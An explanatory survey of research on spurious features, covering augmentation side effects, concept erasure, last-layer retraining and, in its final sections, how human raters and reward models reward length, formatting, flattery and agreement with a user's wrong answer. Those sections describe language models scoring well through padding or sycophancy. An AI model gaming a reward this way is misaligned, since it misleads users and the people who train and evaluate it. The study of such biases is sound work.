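Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that some of the reported harm came from the test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if several would be reasonable. The average drop in accuracy in the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from about 5 points to 1 when they used human-checked labels that allow more than one answer per photograph. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy on these labels.

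Other losses remained. With the improved labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 on the original labels, though no class lost more than 11. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the largest losses:

- In 53 per cent, the classes were similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- In 21 per cent, the two objects often appeared together.
- In 16 per cent, the classes had almost the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
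- In 10 per cent, the classes were unrelated, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Augmentation can create a misaligned function when objects appear together. Graduates often wear an academic gown with a mortarboard, the flat square cap. If a photograph of both is labelled "academic gown", a crop may contain only the cap but keep the label, so the network learns to label mortarboards as gowns.

### Ignoring texture isn't always safer

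Many developers alter textures during training because they expect a network that relies on shape to do better on unfamiliar pictures. Qiu, Kan and colleagues tested this in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2024), using 64 classes of animals and 64 of man-made objects. They trained some networks on shape alone, using edge drawings and similar maps, and others on texture alone, using photographs cut into squares and shuffled. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained on all 128 classes. The corrupted pictures cover 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather.

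| Test pictures | Shape only | Texture only |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 68 | 75 |
| Man-made objects | 72 | 64 |
| Corrupted animals | 24 | 26 |
| Corrupted man-made objects | 33 | 20 |

So for animals, removing texture may remove the more useful of the two cues. But the shuffled squares still contain eyes and other small shapes, which some researchers would count as shape.

Qiu and colleagues also trained two networks on ordinary photographs, adding shape pictures for one and texture pictures for the other. The shape network did better on average across the corruptions, with 45.6 per cent against 41.3. But the texture network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the picture, by margins ranging from 0.3 points for one kind of blur to 6.6 for another. Blurring and bending damage outlines more than textures, so a network that has learned to ignore texture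 can't use the most informative features that remain.

A second comparison used the simple changes from AugMix. On the corrupted pictures, networks trained with changes that mostly affect colour and texture averaged 58.1 per cent, and those trained with changes that mostly affect shape averaged 55.4. Training with both kinds raised the average to 61.5, but the resulting network did slightly worse than the one trained with shape changes on three of the four blurs and on elastic distortion.

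### Adjusting the changes to the class or picture

Varying the augmentation by class can fail when some classes need a feature that others don't. Balestriero and colleagues cropped only the classes that benefited from it, but the other classes still lost accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why this can happen. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network begins to label wheels as cars. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the mislabelled images are the crops of cars.

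They therefore looked for the classes that the network increasingly predicted by mistake, and cropped those less. For each class, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest missed examples and false alarms combined. The table shows their results on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
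| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Weaker for 50 classes predicted by mistake | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The last approach gave the affected classes nearly half the gain that mild cropping did, with almost no loss elsewhere. Protecting the classes that had lost accuracy made them much worse. A developer who finds that one class has lost accuracy should therefore check which other class's altered pictures have started to resemble it.

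Pictures in the same class can still differ greatly, so Qiu and colleagues train separate parts of a network to extract shape, texture and a balanced mixture, and another part to weight each one for a given picture. They report better results than popular augmentation methods on several kinds of unfamiliar image. But the network learns these weights from labelled data, so it may give a high weight to a misaligned cue that predicts the labels.

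Object counting has a similar overlap, because crowd density differs between places but is also what a counting system has to measure. Training the system to ignore all differences in density would defeat its purpose. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting*, match features only between regions of the same kind, such as background with background, or crowds of the same density in different places.

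### Checking or changing the label

Developers can also keep the strong changes and correct the labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues did this for MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They used the algorithm from Tramèr and colleagues to alter 500 digits and asked ten people to label each one. They retrained two networks on these digits, once with the original labels and once with the most common human label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary digits, on digits with small changes that keep the human label, and on 100 digits edited by hand to change the human label.

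| Network | Ordinary digits | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Standard, retrained with original labels | 7.9 | 7.8 | 25.9 |
| Standard, retrained with human labels | 95.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarially trained, retrained with original labels | 92.0 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| Adversarially trained, retrained with human labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
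| Trained on both kinds of change together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Human labels were far better than the original ones, but they didn't improve the standard network. In the adversarially trained network, they raised accuracy on changed digits by 9 points and lowered it on the other kind of change by 37. Training on both kinds together gave the best compromise. That training was unstable, and one intermediate version reached 87 and 76 per cent on the two kinds of change. Five hundred altered digits is a small set, so more human labels might have helped further.

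It takes less work to ask people about a sample of the altered pictures than to label every one, and the limits can be tightened if too many labels have changed. The choice of sample matters. With the same limit of 0.4, the algorithm changed the agreed label of 37 per cent of digits, while a person with an image editor changed it for 88 per cent. Checking only the algorithm's pictures would have made the limit look much safer than it was.

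Once a network has learned to ignore a change, its loss on the mislabelled pictures is low and the search stops selecting them. A developer who inspects only the pictures selected at the end of training could therefore miss the mislabelled ones that caused the network to ignore the change.

Some methods automatically change the label along with the picture. MixUp, for example, blends two training pictures and their labels, so a picture that is 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent cat gets a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". Balestriero and colleagues note that such methods give the network information about the uncertainty the change introduces. But a formula sets these targets, and people looking at the blended picture might see only a dog.

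Qiu and colleagues describe earlier work that applied the same idea to pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, splitting the label between the two classes. This improved accuracy on several benchmarks. However, people almost always label a cat with elephant skin "cat", so a label that is partly "elephant" trains the network away from f_h.

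## Separating features inside a model's internal representation

The same pixels carry a triangle's shape and its colour, and a publisher's style runs through every sentence of a news article. A trained network turns each input into new lists of numbers, layer by layer, and these may separate features that pixels or words combine. In the earlier example, describing an input by x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂ removed an overlap between two functions. If a network has learned a similar re-description, a developer could remove a feature from its internal numbers without working out how the picture or text would look without that feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, justify working inside the network on the grounds that nobody knows how to change the words of a text to remove most sensitive concepts.

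### The two conditions on a representation

Wang and colleagues split the model into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder e turns an input x into a list of numbers e(x), called its representation. The decoder d turns the representation into a label, so θ(x) = d(e(x)). In image classifiers, the decoder is often just the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class.

They define f_h′ and f_m′ as versions of the two labelling functions that take the representation instead of the input. The two separability conditions, with the second corrected as before, then become:

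- **Separability of features (A4-1′):** A(f_h′, e(x)) ∩ A(f_m′, e(x)) = ∅ for every input x.
- **Separability of input space (A4-2′):** permitted changes to the features that f_m′ uses never change the label that f_h′ gives.

Wang and colleagues note that neither condition holds for every encoder. For example, let s be 1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. An encoder that outputs only s + c gives 2 for a red triangle, −2 for a blue circle and 0 for both a blue triangle and a red circle. No function of this number can label both of the last two correctly, so f_h′ doesn't exist. The encoder is still adequate for the training data, which contain only red triangles and blue circles.

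Another encoder might output two numbers, s + c and s − c. This loses no information, but the active sets overlap on every input. For example, a red triangle gives 2 and 0, and the 2 alone determines both shape and colour. The overlap disappears if weighted sums count as features, because half the sum of the two numbers is s and half their difference is c. Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction in the space of representations rather than as a single number.

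### Training the encoder against a side classifier

Developers can try to make the encoder discard the unwanted features. Wang and colleagues derive a method that minimises

(1/n) Σ [ℓ(d(e(x)), y) − ℓ(f_m′(e(x)), y)],

where f_m′ is now a side classifier, a second network that learns to predict the label from the unwanted features in the representation. Training alternates between improving the side classifier and changing the encoder and decoder to lower the whole expression. Because of the minus sign, the expression falls when the side classifier does worse. For example, an encoder that reduces the side classifier from 90 per cent confidence in the right label to guessing between two classes raises its loss from 0.11 to 0.69.

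The side classifier must be unable to use the wanted features, for instance because its design limits it to small patches of an image. If it could use everything the decoder uses, it could match the decoder's loss, and the difference would be zero for every encoder.

Alternatively, the side classifier can predict an extra annotation, such as which domain an example came from. The best-known method of this kind is the domain-adversarial neural network. But the same problem arises if the annotation always matches the label in training. For example, if colour always matches shape, the side classifier can predict a drawing's colour from its shape, and the encoder can prevent this only by discarding the shape as well.

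In the nine-class ImageNet experiment, this approach beat the plain network by 3 points on average. Of three other methods for reducing texture bias, ReBias gained 2 points, RUBi gained 1 and LearnedMixin lost 14. LearnedMixin did worse than the plain network on all four tests, so discouraging a feature can hurt performance more than it helps.

Kumar and colleagues tested side classifiers on text. One task, from the MultiNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which often accompany contradictions. Two other tasks used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the unwanted concept. The researchers varied κ, the share of examples on which the task label and the concept label agree, from 0.5 to 1.

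They measured reliance on the concept using the examples where the two labels disagree. Their spuriousness score is the difference in accuracy on these examples between the model and a "clean" classifier, divided by the clean classifier's accuracy. The clean classifier cannot have learned the concept because its training data contained only one value of it. If the model scores 60 per cent and the clean classifier 80, the spuriousness score is 0.25.

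On MultiNLI, training against a side classifier lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues started with a clean classifier, this training caused it to start using the concept.

The side classifier's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at about κ, which is how well the task features alone predict the concept. We therefore can't tell from this accuracy whether the concept's own features are gone. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training favors an encoder that keeps some of the concept, because this separates the task's classes more widely.

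### Removing a direction by projection

A developer can also leave the encoder alone and edit its output. Suppose u and v are directions of length 1 for the wanted and unwanted features. Projection subtracts from a representation z whatever part of it lies along v:

Pz = z − (v·z)v.

If shape lies along (1, 0) and colour along (0, 1), the two directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Removing colour from (3, 2) leaves (3, 0), so the shape part is unchanged.

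Now suppose colour lies along (0.71, 0.71), at 45 degrees to shape. The shape direction (1, 0) has a component of 0.71 along colour, so projecting out colour turns it into (1, 0) − 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, −0.5). This halves its squared length from 1 to 0.5.

In general, projecting out colour leaves a share 1 − ρ² of shape's squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A slanted projection can avoid this loss by deleting colour and preserving shape exactly. In the 45-degree example, it turns (x, y) into (x − y, 0). But Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) also calculate, in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, that it lengthens some other vectors, by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²) in the worst case, so it can magnify noise.

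| Angle between the directions | Squared length left by ordinary projection | Smallest possible worst-case magnification if shape stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 5.76 |
| 0° or 180° | 0 | Impossible |

Projection can shorten a vector without losing information. In the 45-degree example, a decoder that computes x − y gives 0 for the colour direction and 1 for the shape direction. It still gives 1 for shape after ordinary projection, because it already ignored the colour that was removed. A decoder that reads only x gives 0.5 for shape instead of 1. The damage therefore depends partly on the decoder, and retraining the decoder may repair it unless the two features lie on the same line.

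Samanta and colleagues tested that extreme case in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct the features from them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions. In 30 such networks, removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance but raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

The researchers also trained the networks to stop reporting B while keeping the encoder fixed. This didn't affect A, but it hid B without removing it. Detection of B fell to 0.504, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then rose to 0.820 when the researchers restored one number, the bias of B's output. When they let the encoder change as fast as the decoder, B's vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.002 and restoring the bias no longer helped, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of B.

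Opposite directions can also arise without anyone imposing them. They appeared in 13 of 240 training runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when the data made A and B much less likely to occur together. That change in the data also affected how often each feature occurred, so reduced co-occurrence may not be the only cause of the increase.

### How a probe can find the wrong direction

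Projection requires a known direction, which researchers usually find by training a probe to predict the unwanted concept from the representation. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can also use wanted features, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Common training methods favour a wide margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest examples, and a probe can widen its margin by using features correlated with the concept.

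They illustrate this with a classifier that predicts people's professions and should ignore gender. In an invented numerical version, the first coordinate represents profession, the second represents gender, and the examples nearest the dividing line are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only gender has a margin of 1, while one that uses both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41. Training therefore produces the direction (0.71, 0.71), and projecting out that direction turns (p, g) into ((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2).

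Suppose the original classifier used only the first coordinate, so it ignored gender. Two people in the same profession start at (1, 2) and (1, −4). After the operation meant to remove gender, their first coordinates are −0.5 and 2.5, so the classifier now assigns them different professions because of their gender.

Null-space projection trains a new probe after each projection and removes that probe's direction too. In a two-dimensional representation, removing two different directions deletes everything. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to clean classifiers, whose accuracy shouldn't have changed. On MultiNLI, it eventually reduced their accuracy to chance at every correlation level tested except κ = 0.5, where the task and concept labels were unrelated. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

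Stopping the removal early doesn't reliably help. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. With κ at 0.8, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to drop, a larger shift than before any removal.

These results also undermine a common test of which concepts a model uses. In amnesic probing, researchers remove a concept by null-space projection and treat a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model relied on it. But the clean classifiers lost accuracy even though they had not used the concept. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method on a clean classifier first.

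### Newer erasure methods

The side effects of removing a concept depend on the method as well as the overlap between features. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) limit each edit to directions in which the representations of similar natural inputs already vary. They remove the concept in small steps, guided by a probe that can detect nonlinear patterns, then train a new probe to look for what remains.

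Tests of MANCE, a method for removing a concept from a model's internal representation, covered 13 language models and three concepts. Each concept was paired with a control that the edit should preserve, such as profession when removing gender. When a method could lower accuracy on the control by at most 3 percentage points, a fresh probe for the removed concept still beat guessing by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE, which removes linear traces of a concept, and by 13.8 points after null-space projection. After the strongest version of MANCE, the average was 0.0 points. That average excludes 2 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, because MANCE exceeded the limit on them.

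Overlap still made removal harder. The strongest version removed gender to chance level in only 3 of the 13 language models with a limit of 1 point, but in 12 with a limit of 5 points. In a test on 40 face attributes, it stayed within the 1-point limit for 39 when the controls were the attributes least correlated with the one being removed, and for 19 when they were the most correlated. Wearing lipstick, for instance, has a correlation of about 0.80 with the dataset's label for sex.

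Some of this conflict is unavoidable. If a representation still reveals who is wearing lipstick, anyone can use that to guess the person's sex better than chance. A probe that performs at chance may therefore have missed some information. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with a particular kind of probe rather than guarantees, and they can detect damage only to the controls they chose.

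Image generators have similar problems. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), standard removal assumes that the target's direction contains only the target. In *OrthoEraser* (2026), directly suppressing the units that carried harmful content also damaged harmless content. The resulting images scored 16.64 on FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images (lower is better). Removing only the part orthogonal to the harmless features scored 1.15.

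### Retraining only the last layer

A developer may not need to delete any features if the representation already contains the wanted ones and the decoder gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual scenery. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and scenery was 38.4 per cent. When the network was tested on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, its worst-class accuracy was 94 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent achieved by a network trained on birds against grey. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the scenery when the two conflicted.

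To fix this, they discard the last layer and train a new one on a small dataset in which all combinations are equally common. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this retraining. The average weights each combination by its share of the original training data.

| Dataset and task | Unwanted feature | Worst combination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | Scenery | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
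| CelebA: blond hair | Sex | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The new layer can learn to ignore scenery because its training data include the missing combinations. Training this layer takes far fewer such examples than training a whole network, but someone still has to find or make them.

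The method also fails if the encoder hasn't learned the wanted feature well enough. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, but the digit was much easier to learn. A new last layer couldn't recover the vehicle reliably when the two always matched in training, but it came close to the best achievable accuracy when they matched 99 per cent of the time. When the bottom half showed something easier to learn, such as clothing or other digits, the method worked well even if the two halves always matched.

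Texture was harder to counter than scenery. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures raised its shape bias by only 13 points, while training the whole network on them raised it by 60. The new last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0 to 65.1 per cent. The earlier layers may not represent shape and texture separately enough for a weighted sum to select one of them.

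Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer re-training on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for unwanted features in text. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks a text for it. Running the programs on the training data labels every example, so nobody has to annotate the groups before retraining the last layer. The researchers also test whether changing a pattern alters the classifier's answer. Changing patterns associated with contradiction altered the answers of the language model BERT but not those of the related model RoBERTa.

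### Letting people choose which features to delete

People can also supply knowledge of f_h by inspecting the model's features instead of labelling new examples. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The paper used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This often makes each feature easier to interpret.

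The researchers found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers and examined the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the results in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the gender label, where chance is 50 per cent.

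| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After deletion and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The further training used only the original biographies of male professors and female nurses. With most of the gender features removed, the classifier learned to recognise profession from the same ambiguous data. The classifier almost matched one trained on all four combinations of gender and profession, so the features for the two must have been close to separable in this representation.

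The choice of features affected the result. When the researchers used the balanced data to find and delete the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy on the worst combination reached only 41.5 per cent. They couldn't select neurons by inspection because almost none had a clear meaning.

The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and two professions that are easy to tell apart. A larger model might have many more features to inspect, including some that combine wanted and unwanted information. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing one feature throughout an image lowered an aircraft classifier's score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. The evidence was spread over many features and parts of the image, so deleting one feature may leave most of an unwanted cue intact.

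Researchers now use the biography task to compare sparse autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) explains that a classifier improves more on balanced data if the autoencoder has isolated the unwanted attribute in separate features. The paper's training method consistently beat the standard one on this test for a small Pythia model. So separability depends on both the network and the tool that divides its representation into features.

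A language model can replace the human inspector. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks the weights of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, into components and describes each in a few words. A language model picked out the components related to backgrounds, and the researchers set them to zero. Without any training images, this raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent overall and from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background. Deleting the same number of components at random slightly lowered both figures. The remaining 12-point gap between overall and worst-combination accuracy may be partly due to background information that the edit did not remove.

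### Matching human similarity judgements

Researchers at Google DeepMind reorganised whole representations to match the way people group objects, instead of removing an unwanted feature. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe a test in which people and vision models chose the odd one out of three pictures. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably chose the cake. But given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, while most models chose the cat, relying more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

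The researchers had millions of human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large model without overfitting. They therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze an existing vision model and trained a small adapter on its output to reproduce the human judgements.
2. They used this combined model to generate millions of similar judgements about a million other images, a dataset called AligNet.
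3. They trained other vision models on the generated judgements.

The retrained models placed two dogs closer together and an owl and a truck further apart. Lampinen and Greff report that the models agreed with people much more often, learned new categories better from a single example and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. The models were also less certain about choices that took people longer to make.

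A small adapter could reproduce many human judgements, which suggests that the frozen model already represented much of what people use. People and models may therefore share many features but weight them differently, as in the network that recognised birds but gave more weight to the scenery. The adapter's success doesn't show that the shared features are separable from the unwanted ones. Moving the representations of two dogs closer together could reduce the influence of their backgrounds without removing it, and the odd-one-out test doesn't change the background while keeping the animal fixed.

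Similarity also differs from a labelling function. People may group a poodle with a golden retriever when the third picture is a truck, but a model that names breeds has to use the differences between the two dogs. If colour influences which picture people choose, a model trained to reproduce their choices will learn to use colour too.

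## Human judgements that depend on the unwanted feature

The function that people's recorded labels follow, f_r, can differ from the intended function, f_h. For example, an engineer may approve code whose bugs are too subtle to find. The two functions seldom differ when people sort triangles from circles, but they can differ greatly when people judge which of two chatbot answers is better.

Suppose raters are meant to choose the more accurate answer but actually choose the longer one, and the longer answer is also the more accurate in 80 of 100 comparisons. Then f_h, which follows accuracy, agrees with 80 of the recorded labels, while f_r, which follows length, agrees with all 100. The colour and shape functions fit their training data equally well, so one correctly labelled blue triangle could rule out the colour function. Here, the data already include 20 comparisons on which f_h and f_r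 disagree, but the raters' labels match f_r in all of them. More comparisons from the same raters would add more labels that favour length, and a held-out test wouldn't help if those raters labelled it too.

Length is now in the active set of the recorded labels. If a developer pads the rejected answer until it is longer than the other and keeps the old label, that label is right according to f_h but wrong according to f_r. Any change that reverses which answer is longer makes the old label wrong according to f_r. The developer therefore has to decide which function defines "correct" before checking whether a change preserves the label.

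### How reward models use the comparisons

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alternatively, the developer can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. Either way, a small bonus for length can have a large effect, because making an answer longer is often easier than making it correct.

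### Needed words and padding

Suppose someone asks how to renew a passport, and a complete answer has four steps of 20 words each. The intended function ranks the answer with more of the needed steps higher.

| Answer | Needed steps | Words of padding | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 120 |

B and D contain the same steps but differ in length. A developer can add or remove the padding without affecting the intended label, so length is separable from quality in this pair. B is longer than A because it includes the steps that A lacks, and nobody can shorten B to 40 words without removing half of what the person needs. Unlike the blue triangle, a four-step answer in 40 words is a missing combination that nobody can create.

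The effect of correcting for length depends on the same difference. If the data contain only unpadded answers and quality is the number of steps, quality rises by 0.05 points per word. Subtracting 0.05 points per word would give A and B the same score of zero. If every answer has four steps and only the padding varies, any bonus for length in the recorded choices comes from the padding, and subtracting it removes no credit for quality.

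Describing answers by their steps and their padding removes the overlap, much as re-describing x₁ and x₂ did earlier. The unwanted feature is the padding, which total length measures poorly.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) similarly separated the amount of information in an answer from qualities, such as correctness, that don't depend on length. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, it won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. The judge was GPT-4, so this is evidence about an automated rater rather than people. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, notes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, but it leaves open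 whether people judge the same way.

### What human raters favour

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) estimates the effect of style on votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It extends the usual calculation, which predicts votes from the difference between the models' estimated strengths, by adding terms for differences in length and formatting. The coefficient for length was 0.249, eight times the next largest, 0.031 for lists. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists may be the appeal of longer answers.

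Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warns that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question includes the working. In that case, controlling for style also removes some of the credit for quality.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for influential features without choosing them in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets, then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

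| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena votes) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
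| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The labelling function a dataset records therefore depends on who votes and where. Many developers mix these datasets and so train one model on labels that partly contradict each other.

The best evidence on confidence comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. Assertiveness ratings correlated with quality ratings at 0.68. That alone doesn't show a bias, since better answers might also sound more assertive, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They found that the crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

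People seem to favour flattery less than language-model judges do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. About half the time, they preferred the version that flattered or agreed with the user, while the language-model judges preferred it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

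### What reward models add to the raters' preferences

A reward model can depend on an unwanted feature more than its raters do. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list structure, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. Small imbalances like these may be enough for a model to learn a much stronger rule. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1 per cent of the data could produce a significant bias.

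Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly a reward model rewards each feature. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features were present in each text in the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted the model to learn. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score, with the other features and the prompt held constant.

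Between an earlier reward model trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it, the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the model towards the intended features, but eloquence still raised the reward substantially. Whether this is a fault depends on f_h, since a clearly written answer may be more helpful.

In 26 per cent of pairs, the later model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Not all of these disagreements are model errors. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73 per cent of all pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. In the rest, its choice matched the human one in 86 per cent of pairs where both reward models also matched it, but in only 34 per cent of pairs where neither did. Some of the human labels may therefore be wrong by the developers' own standard. The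 three models could also be making the same mistake, and Revel and colleagues found that some feature labels changed depending on which language model assigned them.

They also rewrote a random 1 per cent of the pairs in a different tone and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed. The reward model's agreement with people's original choices fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and mismatches became more likely when the preferred answer lost its positive tone. This is a perturbation test of the kind described earlier, but nobody asked people to choose again between the rewritten answers. If tone influenced the original raters, some of their choices would have changed as well.

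### Agreement can be part of being correct

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly without help. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured 58 per cent of wrong suggestions and 99.6 per cent of correct ones.

The researchers tried to remove agreement by projecting out its direction in the models' internal representations. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. This is hard because an answer to a yes-or-no question is correct if it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with a user who is wrong. If the question and the user's view stay the same, changing whether the answer agrees always changes whether it is correct.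 This is the XOR pattern again, up to a swap of labels, so correctness depends on both agreement and whether the user is right. In contrast, a developer can delete praise for the user's insight without changing the answer.

Projection worked better for length and hedging. On school maths problems, most of the newer reward models had overcorrected for length and were less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was verbose. Removing the direction for verbosity narrowed this gap, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent, and removing the direction for uncertainty made that drop smaller.

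### Training on wanted and unwanted features separately

Developers can also build the distinction into the training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then had it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. They labelled the better version as preferred, which trains the reward model to respond to that attribute.

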